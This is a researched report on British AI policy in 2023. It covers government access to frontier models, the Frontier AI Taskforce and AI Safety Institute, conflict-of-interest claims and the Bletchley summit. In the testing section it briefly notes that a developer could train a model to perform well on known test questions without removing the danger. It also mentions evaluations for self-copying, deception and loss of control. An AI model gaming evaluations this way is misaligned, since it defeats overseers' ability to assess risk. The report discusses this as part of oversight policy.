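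According to TIME, it quickly became clear that the government could do the tests it wanted through a chat interface, and officials then dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. But reports from the time suggest that this took longer. On 29 September, Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) summarised a *Financial Times* story that officials were still negotiating to examine the internal operations of the companies' models. The developers were reluctant because they feared revealing proprietary information or becoming targets for cyberattacks.

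Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, which relays the same story, adds that the two sides had discussed sharing weights. An Anthropic spokesperson warned of "significant security implications" and preferred delivering the model through an API "and seeing if that can work for both sides". Anthropic was therefore still describing the API as something to try more than three months after the speech. A source close to the discussions said the companies had reasonable concerns and no button they could "just press to make it happen".

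The government and the companies openly wanted different things here, which was rare in 2023, and the companies won. No law required them to share anything. According to TIME, officials decided it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to risk the access they already had. How much the government lost is less clear. Officials may have correctly concluded that they did not need the weights, or they may have settled for less once they knew what they could get. Irving later told TIME that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed that access in future, which suggests that the second explanation is partly right.

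### Testing without logs

Another problem with testing on the companies' computers was that their staff might watch. A company that knew the government's questions could train its model to behave well on them without removing the underlying danger. Google DeepMind acknowledged a related weakness in its reply, which was that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

According to TIME, the two sides settled this with a compromise. The companies would not keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they would ask about a harmless one. Irving reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

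The workaround is sensible for measuring knowledge and skill. It is less useful for checking safeguards, because a model may help with a harmless virus but refuse to discuss a lethal one. It also cannot show whether a model has learned a particular secret.

Matt Clifford described the arrangement a little differently to MPs that November. He called it "logging-free access", in which the government's inputs "would not be used in any future version of the model". That protection is narrower than the one in TIME, because a company could store every question and let its staff read them while still leaving them out of its training data. Clifford told the MPs that he could not go into detail, so he may have been giving one consequence of a broader rule. In either version, the testers largely had to trust the companies, because the tests ran on machines that the companies controlled.

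Access has since deepened. In 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards, so companies can evidently share much more than a chat interface without handing over model weights.

### Clifford's evidence to MPs

Clifford was speaking to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, days after the Bletchley summit, where he had been one of the Prime Minister's two representatives (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Dawn Butler, a member of the committee, asked whether the developers at the summit had agreed to provide full access to their models. Clifford said that "we have not asked at this stage for full model weights".

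TIME's account is consistent with the claim that officials were not asking for weights, since by then they had dropped the request, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that they had not asked. Clifford was discussing written access agreements still under negotiation with the three companies, so he may have meant only that round of talks. Or weights may have come up in the summer without anyone formally requesting them, though TIME's report that officials regretted asking counts against this.

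Clifford might also not have known. He told the committee that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, after the first exchanges. But the *Financial Times* story came out while he was there, and he was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. Most likely, he accurately described the government's position in November but left out how it had reached that position. The MPs could easily have concluded that officials had never wanted the weights.

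Clifford and TIME also give different reasons for the arrangement. Clifford presented it as following from the principle that governments should test a model in whatever form the public will use it. Testers should test a chatbot by chatting to it, but they should be able to fine-tune a model if customers can, and should have the whole model if the company plans to publish it. In TIME's account, the companies objected first and officials then found that a chat interface was enough. Both accounts could be true if officials adopted the principle after the companies refused.

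The principle is reasonable for finding out what an ordinary customer could do with a model. It is less suited to assessing the risk from theft, because a thief would have the weights and could remove the safeguards. It also misses dangers that arise inside the company before release. Clifford called it a minimum and thought that in many cases the companies themselves would say it did not go far enough. It fell short of the "deep model access" that the Taskforce had described two months earlier.

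### What the companies stood to gain and lose

Providing access through an API was a fairly small burden for the companies. OpenAI had already opened GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, whose testers found early versions ineffective at copying themselves. Government testers might find something embarrassing just before a launch, or leak it. They might also delay the launch, and Clifford pointed out to the committee that each month of testing keeps a product from customers for a month. A voluntary promise limited these risks because a company could stop cooperating. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

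The companies had more to gain. Executives who had just warned the public about extinction could now point to a government that was checking their work. The companies would also get expertise they could not buy. Clifford explained that private companies do not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. TIME writes that AISI could be seen as a taxpayer-funded helper to several multibillion-dollar companies.

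Influence over the tests was probably worth more in the long run. Google DeepMind wrote that leading laboratories should help to develop evaluations, "including by developing the expertise of policymakers". Policymakers badly needed the help, but it meant that the companies would be teaching the people who would examine them. The Next Web had warned in June that, without an established legal framework, the companies could influence Britain's approach to the safety of their technology.

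Anthropic was making similar offers in the United States. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), sent to an American government agency that same month, Anthropic said it wanted to help develop evaluations and build an auditing framework that government agencies could use. It also had a competitive reason to favour public testing. After the Bletchley summit, it argued that independent testing would let companies with fewer resources compete with large ones on the same safety evaluations, which would have suited Anthropic more than Google.

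The company documents do not settle whether the companies offered access to avoid something stricter, such as licensing. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to train or release a model, whereas the June promise let officials look at models without giving them any power to stop one. Google DeepMind hoped that the Taskforce's work and the white paper would lead to "proportionate" rules, and did not want innovation "unnecessarily stifled". Anthropic called good measurement a foundation for sensible regulation, and presented its own safety policy as a possible prototype for regulation and "not as an alternative" to it. Companies say such things partly for effect, but DeepMind's position is easier to reconcile with a preference for testing over licensing than Anthropic's is.

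### Whose idea it was

TIME credits Sunak with getting each chief executive to agree at the May meeting, and he may well have been the one who asked. Outside testing before release already existed, and his promise added a government to the testers. Besides GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center's team had assessed Anthropic's models before release, as the Frontier AI Taskforce acknowledged, and the joint proposal of 25 May had also included outside testing.

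The independent advocates working most closely on British policy had a different priority. In the week of the speech, the Centre for the Governance of AI published Mulani and Whittlestone's plan for a pilot, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which was asking for much the same pilot in its reply to the white paper. The two had interviewed policy researchers, officials from several departments and staff at frontier companies, so they had almost certainly started before Sunak's announcement.

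They wanted developers of the most powerful models to send voluntary reports to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence before, during and after training. The first would arrive at least a month before training began, if possible, and another at least a month before release. Each report would cover the computing power involved and the results of every evaluation, including tests for dangerous abilities. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme.

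Mulani and Whittlestone saw Sunak's promise as a useful addition, but noted that nobody had yet put it into practice. They doubted that early access alone would give ministers enough warning, because officials cannot test a model still in training and, in 2023, lacked the skills to repeat some of the companies' own evaluations. They also recognised that a company required to report bad results under the reporting scheme may stop looking for them. They therefore suggested that the government promise to use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps protect companies from some legal liability.

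The June promise included none of this reporting. If either think tank had designed it, it would probably have covered computing power and test results as well as access to the model. At least one company leader publicly supported telling governments more. In an interview that Mulani and Whittlestone cite, Sam Altman said he wanted officials to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing" immediately.

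Advocates' influence on the promise was therefore probably indirect. The Alignment Research Center's example must have made Sunak's request easier to accept. The companies had more direct control, since they agreed the wording, kept the model weights and negotiated the terms of testing. Some government would probably have got access eventually even if Sunak had not asked, since the American AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. But by then the companies had more than a year's experience of the British arrangement, which may have made them more willing to sign.

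## The Frontier AI Taskforce: who designed, led and advised it

### From British capability to risk

The Taskforce that was to use the companies' promised access was originally meant to build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models and to spread their use. The UK government announced its initial funding in a press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They modelled the team on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic and wanted it to report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

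Safety was part of the plan. Michelle Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability Britain could develop, because the public and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it. But ministers did not mention testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. One early reader thought the money was more likely to advance AI's capabilities than its safety. The reader's post, *The UK government has recently made some big investments in AI*, appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and is a large source of support for AI safety work.

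The government's own descriptions of the Taskforce show when its purpose changed:

| Date in 2023 | Purpose the government gave |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Build British capability, spread adoption, run pilots in public services |
| 18 June | Safety research becomes "a key focus" before the summit |
| 7 September | Evaluate risk from the most advanced models, under the new name Frontier AI Taskforce |
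| 2 November | AISI takes over safety research and testing; the department keeps the other work |

Safety research therefore became the priority sometime between 24 April and 18 June. Geoffrey Hinton's visits, the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement all fell in that period, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which mattered most. TIME writes that in May Sunak sought access to the models so that the Taskforce could test them for dangers, but ministers had not publicly given it that job in April.

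Months later, on 19 September, the department still expected the team to serve its old purpose of strengthening British AI and finding uses for it in the public sector, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve lobbying, is that Britain could not afford the original ambition. Dunn argues that Sunak had to settle for convening discussions because the country had no foundation models of its own. The figures support the cost explanation. The Taskforce's £100 million was worth about $126 million, and Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected the next models to cost 10 to 100 times as much. The whole budget would have paid for about two training runs of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished in 2022, while safety research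 cost far less.

Ministers might have given up on competing with the frontier companies because of the cost, but that doesn't explain why they chose safety research over pilots in hospitals and schools, which were also affordable.

### Matt Clifford and Nitarshan Rajkumar

Published accounts credit two people in particular with creating the Taskforce. According to a TIME profile, Clifford "helped design" it in the spring of 2023. Officially, he advised Sunak and Donelan on its development until they found a chair. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, and thought governments needed protocols for talking to them, like the ones governments have for talking to each other.

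Nitarshan Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher when the Taskforce's chair arrived in June. He had paused a PhD to join in April, after Donelan recruited him. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, he describes spending two years on work that included creating the institute, the summit and a national supercomputing network for AI research. Clifford and the Taskforce's chair endorsed his account of his importance. UKTN also reports that he had advised the department and its predecessor, so he may have been working on AI policy before he took the full-time job. If so, he could have influenced the Taskforce before ministers announced its funding.

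Neither Clifford nor Rajkumar worked for a frontier AI company or a safety nonprofit. Clifford invested in start-ups and chaired a government research agency, and Rajkumar was a young academic. The taskforce's design looks like the work of government insiders, though at least one of them knew the heads of the AI companies well.

The Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* recommended that the Taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister. Under the April announcement, it was already due to report to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the Institute influenced the Taskforce's structure.

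### Ian Hogarth and the race to "God-like AI"

Ministers named Ian Hogarth as the Taskforce's chair on 18 June, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the investment fund Plural, co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI, and had invested in more than 50 AI companies. According to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), spending time with their founders had made him uncomfortable, because he learned things about where the technology was going that the public could not see.

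He had voiced this discomfort publicly in April, in a *Financial Times* essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". He warned that such a system could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth urged companies to spend more on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He also wanted them to put safety first, cooperate instead of competing, and accept some government oversight.

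The Taskforce acted most fully on the request for research, although taxpayers paid for it. It provided only weak oversight, since it could test models but could not require a company to change or withdraw one. It did little at first about cooperation between companies. AISI's founding paper later suggested that the institute could pass safety information between firms that competition law discouraged from sharing it directly.

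The Taskforce did nothing to slow the AI race. Hogarth told TIME that it would give priority to nearer-term dangers, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or design pathogens, over the superintelligence he had written about. This focus was probably easier to defend inside government, and a small team could start on the work at once.

Ministers almost certainly knew about the essay, which TIME calls viral. By choosing Hogarth, who wrote it, they showed that they were comfortable with a chair who had publicly described the companies' race as a threat to humanity. He was also a wealthy technology investor, which may have reassured people who would have worried about a campaigner. The published accounts do not reveal who suggested him. He worked unpaid and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

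Safety advocates noticed Hogarth's call for recruits immediately. Someone with no connection to him copied it onto the effective altruism forum, in a post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force*, and remarked that he seemed to take existential risk seriously. Hogarth had written, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", but eight weeks earlier ministers had set aside the same money for infrastructure and public services. The senior official Emran Mian later told MPs that it was to last for two financial years.

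### The advisers, researchers and partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) named seven advisers, three researchers and six organisations that the Taskforce was working with or about to work with. The table groups them by their main work at the time and lists Rajkumar under universities because of his PhD.

| Background | Advisory board (7) | Researchers (3) | Partners (6) |
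|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other companies | 1: Matt Clifford | 0 | 1: Trail of Bits |
| Universities | 1: Yoshua Bengio | 3: Yarin Gal, David Krueger, Nitarshan Rajkumar | 0 |
| Safety nonprofits | 1: Paul Christiano | 0 | 3: ARC Evals, Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research |
| Security services and national security officials | 3: Anne Keast-Butler, Matt Collins, Alex van Someren | 0 | 0 |
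| Other | 1: Helen Stokes-Lampard | 0 | 2: RAND, Collective Intelligence Project |

Security officials were the largest group on the board. Keast-Butler ran GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Collins was a deputy national security adviser, and van Someren was the chief scientific adviser for national security. Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, was there to speak for people who would use AI in their work.

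Safety nonprofits gained the most among the Taskforce's partners. The Taskforce planned to work closely with ARC Evals on assessing risks before the summit. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and was part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, was to help the Taskforce reach the wider scientific community. These organisations had failed to get a meeting of their own with a minister that year, but they were now helping to decide how the government would study AI risks.

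The zeros for frontier companies cover only current employers. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI, and other people on the list had also worked there, including Heidy Khlaaf, who ran the Trail of Bits project and had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex. The unnamed members of the research team had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three safety research organisations. The Taskforce did not say how many came from each.

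Groups focused on AI's present harms were nearly absent, and no union or rights group appears on the list. The closest is the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit concerned with how the public can help govern new technology. It lent the Taskforce its two co-founders to develop tests of AI's social effects.

By 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had eleven partners, including Apollo Research, a fourth safety organisation. It had also hired Jade Leung directly from OpenAI, where she had worked on governance and regulation. Another hire was Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI who had led an ethics team at Twitter. Chowdhury's role ended within months, when she and the AI Safety Institute agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so she could focus on other projects. Krueger, who had been outspoken about existential risk, returned to his university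 around the same time, so the departures were not simply a defeat for one side.

Hogarth measured the team's growth by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. This total does not show how many people the Taskforce had hired or how good they were. After almost a year, the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

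Recruitment also depended on people inside the companies. After visiting the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that AI researchers there had been telling their contacts to join the Taskforce, and that others had used up goodwill with company leaders to promote its work. He named nobody, but if he was right, some of the pressure on the companies to cooperate came from their own staff and friends.

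### Why companies should not mark their own homework

Hogarth's main argument for the Taskforce was that a neutral third party must develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". A developer that tests its own model has a financial reason to find it safe. It also chooses the questions, decides how thoroughly to test, and can withhold unfavourable results.

Clifford told MPs why this might get worse. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, which he thought responsible, but at the time it had no serious rival selling a similar chatbot. With competitors, he said, it would be under much more pressure to release its next model early. Mian added that the science of testing was so new that there was a strong case for public funding.

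The UK Government also said when it founded AISI that companies had no common standard for their tests and that outsiders could not verify the results. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that private firms might also face legal trouble if they ran national security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge.

The argument is persuasive as a case for independent testers, but less so as a description of what the government set up. A teacher who marks homework can fail a pupil, but AISI would not certify a model as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release it. Its testers also needed the companies' permission to access their models. According to Mian, people in the industry still accepted the principle, and some joined the government because of it.

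### The Citizens' investigation

Shortly before the summit, The Citizens, a nonprofit that does journalism about democracy, data and disinformation, alleged that the Taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest". It blamed the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism for the government's attention to existential risk. Byline Times published a shorter version of the article as *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

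The investigation documents connections for four people:

- Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was also advising Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, and living with its executive director, when it gave OpenAI $30 million.
- Clifford's investment company, Entrepreneur First, had taken money from two co-founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.
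- Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received or been promised about $10 million by Google since 2016.
- Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

Many of these facts come from public pages, including Google's and Open Philanthropy's own, and they are reasonable grounds for asking about conflicts of interest. The Citizens inferred the rest, and did not identify a decision that any of the four had made to please a funder or former employer. It suggested that public money was flowing into private enterprise, and cited a £9 million investment by the Crown Prosecution Service in DXC, a partner of the software company ServiceNow. ServiceNow had bought a start-up that Bengio co-founded, and he still advised ServiceNow on research, but The Citizens did not show that he or the Taskforce had any part in the DXC investment. It phrased several of its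 main claims as questions, such as what part Clifford's connections had played in his selection. It also misreported the June promise, writing that the companies would receive early access to models rather than give it.

The timing counts against its central claim, because safety research was already the priority on 18 June and the government did not announce the board and Krueger's role until 7 September. Bengio, Christiano and Krueger could not have caused the change from those positions, though they might have influenced it earlier in other ways. The suspicion is more plausible for Clifford, who was advising on the Taskforce from April, but his documented connection to DeepMind's founders does not support the claim about effective altruism. The Citizens also left out four of the seven board members, including all three security officials.

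Byline Times had a stronger complaint about disclosure. The government had published the steps Hogarth agreed to take over his investments, but for everyone else the Taskforce wrote only that appointments would follow the department's normal conflicts policy. Byline Times reported that the department did not respond to a request for general comment or to questions about what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

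### From Taskforce to institute

AISI opened on 2 November with Hogarth still as chair and the same advisory board. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the work on public-sector uses and British capability stayed in the department. Ministers had put that work first in the April plan and had mentioned safety mainly as a way to build trust, but only safety now had its own institution. This completed the change that had begun before June.

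The government gave AISI three functions: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information voluntarily. The tests were to cover misuse (such as help with weapons or cyberattacks), the strength of a model's safeguards, its effects on society, and loss of human control. Ministers promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, provided the institute still needed it. TIME put the institute's budget at about ten times that of its American counterpart. AISI is now called the AI Security Institute. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, and Hogarth is still its chair.

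The UK government press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes leaders of seven technology companies, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, welcoming the institute. Even Meta's Nick Clegg praised it, though he was careful to mention "the current challenges AI presents" before risks from technology that did not yet exist. The press release quotes no safety nonprofit. The companies' praise shows that they found the institute acceptable, but not that they had asked for it.

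AISI's remit most resembles what the independent safety advocates had requested, but without the compulsion that many of them wanted. In June, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for a voluntary scheme to share information about models, and the institute's third function is a broader version of this. The institute's list of dangers closely follows the 25 May proposal, including deception and self-replication, although company researchers had also helped to write that proposal. Groups concerned with present harms got tests for bias and discrimination, but only as one item in a programme about advanced models.

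Advocates did not get the pause, the binding standards or a new regulator. That suited companies that wanted to keep control of their releases, but ministers had already decided in March to start without a new law. The proposal closest in form to the Taskforce came from the Tony Blair Institute, which belonged to neither group. It called for a national laboratory that would also guide a regulator, and ministers set up the laboratory without the regulator.

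## The Bletchley Park summit: agenda, guest list and company safety policies

AISI opened on the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a records request put the department's costs for the summit at £27.7 million. Sunak had reportedly invited the three frontier companies in May, but he and his ministers still had to decide what the summit would be about and who else would come.

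### How ministers set the agenda

The main decision about the agenda was to limit it to frontier AI, and ministers had made it by 4 September, when the UK government published the summit's five objectives. Delegates would discuss risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, such as easier access to knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. An older algorithm that wrongly refused people loans was outside this scope, however many people it harmed. Four of the objectives concerned the risks of frontier AI and how to respond to them, and the fifth was to show how safe AI could be used for good.

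In late August, DeepMind and Anthropic had met Michelle Donelan separately, and the advocates had spoken to her at a shared roundtable. Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit, began formal talks with "some frontier AI organisations" only in the week the objectives came out. Donelan met DeepMind and OpenAI in October, a week before the government published the programme. Those meetings could have influenced individual sessions, but they came too late to change the summit's subject.

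The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists eight roundtables for the first day. Four were about risks: misuse, sudden leaps in ability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society, including bias, election disruption and inequality. The other four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Licensing was a listed topic for the session on national governments, so the organisers had allowed for discussion of compulsory rules.

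Some critics saw the companies' influence in the vocabulary. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* linked the phrase "frontier AI" to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is thin evidence because researchers at safety nonprofits used the term too. A commentary, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), argues more broadly that American technology companies had helped turn the debate towards catastrophic risk since ChatGPT's release. It treats this as a benefit because rules are unlikely to work without the companies' support. The companies may have helped shift the general debate, but by September the British government was also hearing about catastrophic risk from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and its own Taskforce.

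### The guest list

The technology department published the guest list only on 31 October, the day before the summit, according to the update log of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023). The Citizens had asked for the names about two weeks before the summit, and officials replied that they did not confirm attendees so early, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit*.

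The list of confirmed attendees, also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, has 27 governments besides Britain's, seven multilateral organisations and 86 other bodies. The 86 divide roughly like this:

| Type | Number | Members or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 34 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Palantir, Tencent |
| Universities and their centres | 17 | Oxford, Stanford, National University of Singapore |
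| Academies and research bodies | 9 | Royal Society, Alan Turing Institute, Mila |
| Safety organisations and a funder | 8 | Alignment Research Center, Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| Present-harms and rights organisations | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML |
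| Others | 11 | RAND, Brookings Institution, techUK, Frontier Model Forum |

The figure for companies matches the count in UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, which also found that half of the 40 bodies in the industry section were headquartered in the United States. The other groupings involve some judgment. For example, officials listed Apollo Research under industry, and the Ada Lovelace Institute only partly belongs with the present-harms groups.

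The guest list had almost equal numbers of safety organisations and present-harms groups, and more than four times as many companies as either. Moving one or two names between categories would not change the overall result. The list supports the complaint that the organisers gave industry far more places than either kind of nonprofit, but not the idea that they welcomed only nonprofits worried about extinction.

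The guest list also included no trade unions. A critic writing in PoliticsHome complained that no human rights groups attended and that the few civil society guests were invited at the last minute. The African Commission is a partial exception to the first complaint, but it is an African Union body, not a campaign group.

Counting organisations also has limits, because the guest list does not show how many of the roughly 150 attendees came from each one or who spoke. A delegate's university is also weak evidence of their opinions. Stuart Russell and Deborah Raji were both affiliated with Berkeley, but Russell had been warning publicly about human extinction, while Raji signed a statement at the summit asking governments to deal with existing harms.

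### The smaller meeting on the second day

On 2 November Sunak held two sessions with a much smaller group. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments and international bodies were to meet first, with companies, academics and civil society joining them for the second session. Donelan chaired a parallel meeting for ministers from all 28 countries at the summit.

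The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries and the European Union as participants in Sunak's session with the companies. China was not among them, although its minister took part in Donelan's meeting. Clifford told MPs that the plan had always been to hold the session without China, because it concerned intrusive security tests and because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

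Nine developers had places. Seven had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British organisers added Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, which Clifford wanted there to represent open-source models (models published for anyone to run and alter). An American list had therefore largely determined which companies sat down with the Prime Minister, and the three from the Downing Street meeting had no special status on it.

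Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, spoke on the second day, which Byline Times had expected to exclude civil society altogether. She warned the executives and heads of government about the power of a few companies over data, computing and capital. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". The official statement names the governments and companies but no civil society participants, so it is hard to say how few there were. The omission reflects the session's outcome, a testing agreement between governments and companies.

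### The open letter and the attendees' statement

On Monday 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and union federations representing tens of millions of workers, according to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

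They called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote existential risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention to harms people were already suffering, such as being fired by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing. They argued that dealing with these harms successfully would also lay the foundations for managing future risks.

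The signatories were right that unions and the main human rights groups had almost no part in the event. They had less evidence for suggesting that the companies had chosen its subject, because they cited the guest list and the topic but no decision that ministers had made at a company's request. Some signatories were also less excluded than the letter implies, since the AI Now Institute and Mozilla both signed it and appeared on the official guest list the next day.

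The second protest was a statement from inside the summit. Scientific American reported that 11 attending organisations had signed it, but the published text, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), lists seven organisations and five individuals. The signatories thought voluntary measures had a poor record. They asked governments to enforce existing laws and to pass new ones requiring independent tests at every stage of an AI system's development and use. They also wanted legal liability for harm and powers for regulators to impose sanctions.

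One of the seven organisations was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the safety think tank that had asked the government in June for binding standards on foundation models. Signing was consistent with its concern about extreme risks, since the statement's demands for mandatory testing and for evaluators free of industry influence were close to the Centre's own. The signatories also complained that companies could not "assign and mark their own homework", much the same phrase that Ian Hogarth used to justify the Taskforce. At least one prominent safety group was therefore closer to the summit's critics than to its hosts on the need for law.

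### Clifford and Mian's reply

Clifford and Emran Mian, an official, answered the critics when they gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee after the summit. Mian said the division between civil society groups focused on present risks and companies focused on existential ones was "massively oversold". He said that companies also worked on bias and that the civil society guests did not all share one view. Clifford rejected the contrast between long-term and short-term risks, because he expected much more powerful models within a year.

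Bias was also on the programme, as Clifford pointed out. Government researchers opened the roundtables by presenting their early work, and one presentation was about bias and social harms. They had found that a model gave less ambitious advice when questions contained hints that the user was working class.

Their reply describes the programme and guest list accurately but does not fully answer the complaint. Bias shared a single roundtable with elections, crime and global inequality, while misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control each had their own. That roundtable also dealt with bias in frontier models, whereas much of what the open letter described involves simpler software.

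Clifford conceded that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk. He expected "fierce international debate" over whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" at Bletchley about what the problem was. So the organisers had some reason to say that reporters had sorted people too neatly into camps, but people did disagree about priorities.

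Both men were defending an event they had helped run. Clifford has since accepted what the committee calls a global lobbying role at Anthropic, though his 2023 statements do not depend on it.

Present harms feature more prominently in the official record of the discussions than they did in the agenda. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants called for action on current risks with the same energy and urgency as on frontier risks. On the second day, ministers raised concerns about deepfakes in the following year's elections, according to the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Inviting critics seems to have influenced the discussions, though perhaps not the resulting agreements.

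### Nick Clegg's complaint and the divided companies

The open letter treated large technology companies as a bloc that benefited from talk of existential risk, but at least one company apparently disliked such talk. According to the former official who spoke to Dunn, Meta's Nick Clegg protested that the focus on safety was putting people off AI and added, "This is really, really bad!"

The recollection is anonymous, undated and more than two years old, but it fits Meta's interests. Meta published its Llama models for others to download, which would become harder the more dangerous people believed such models to be. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its best models. On 31 October, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed an open letter from Mozilla in favour of openness. Clifford told MPs that open source was one of the hardest subjects in the summit's negotiations and roundtables.

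Meta cooperated in public. It attended both days of the summit, published a safety policy when Donelan asked, and joined the testing agreement. Clegg also welcomed AISI. Meta therefore accepted the government's programme even though it did not want the programme's emphasis. The same may be true of other companies that said nothing in private or whose complaints nobody has reported.

If Clegg did protest, ministers overruled a much larger company than OpenAI or Anthropic on the summit's subject. That would be evidence against the claim that "Big Tech" as a whole put existential risk on the agenda, but not against the narrower claim that the frontier companies did. Meta did not lose much, since the chair's summary recorded that open-source models might bring particular risks but might also help innovation and transparency, and left the question for later summits.

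Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the companies' readiness to sign up to a risk-based approach "immediately set off red flags". She would have preferred rules built around people's rights. Her suspicion is reasonable, but a company may sign a voluntary text because it helped to write it, because it agrees with it, or because refusing would look bad, which was probably Meta's reason.

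### Responsible scaling, from a nonprofit to a government paper

One idea on the agenda, the responsible scaling policy, is unusually well documented. Such a policy sets out how capable a model its developer can handle safely with existing safeguards, and at what point the developer would stop until it had better ones. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing team, developed the framework, and Paul Christiano supplied much of the thinking behind it.

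*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, explains these policies using the example of biological weapons. The developer tests its models for signs that they could help someone build such a weapon. If a model can, the developer needs safeguards that stop users from getting this help, and security strong enough to prevent anyone from stealing the weights. If it cannot block the help, it must not release the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must stop building models with that ability until it can.

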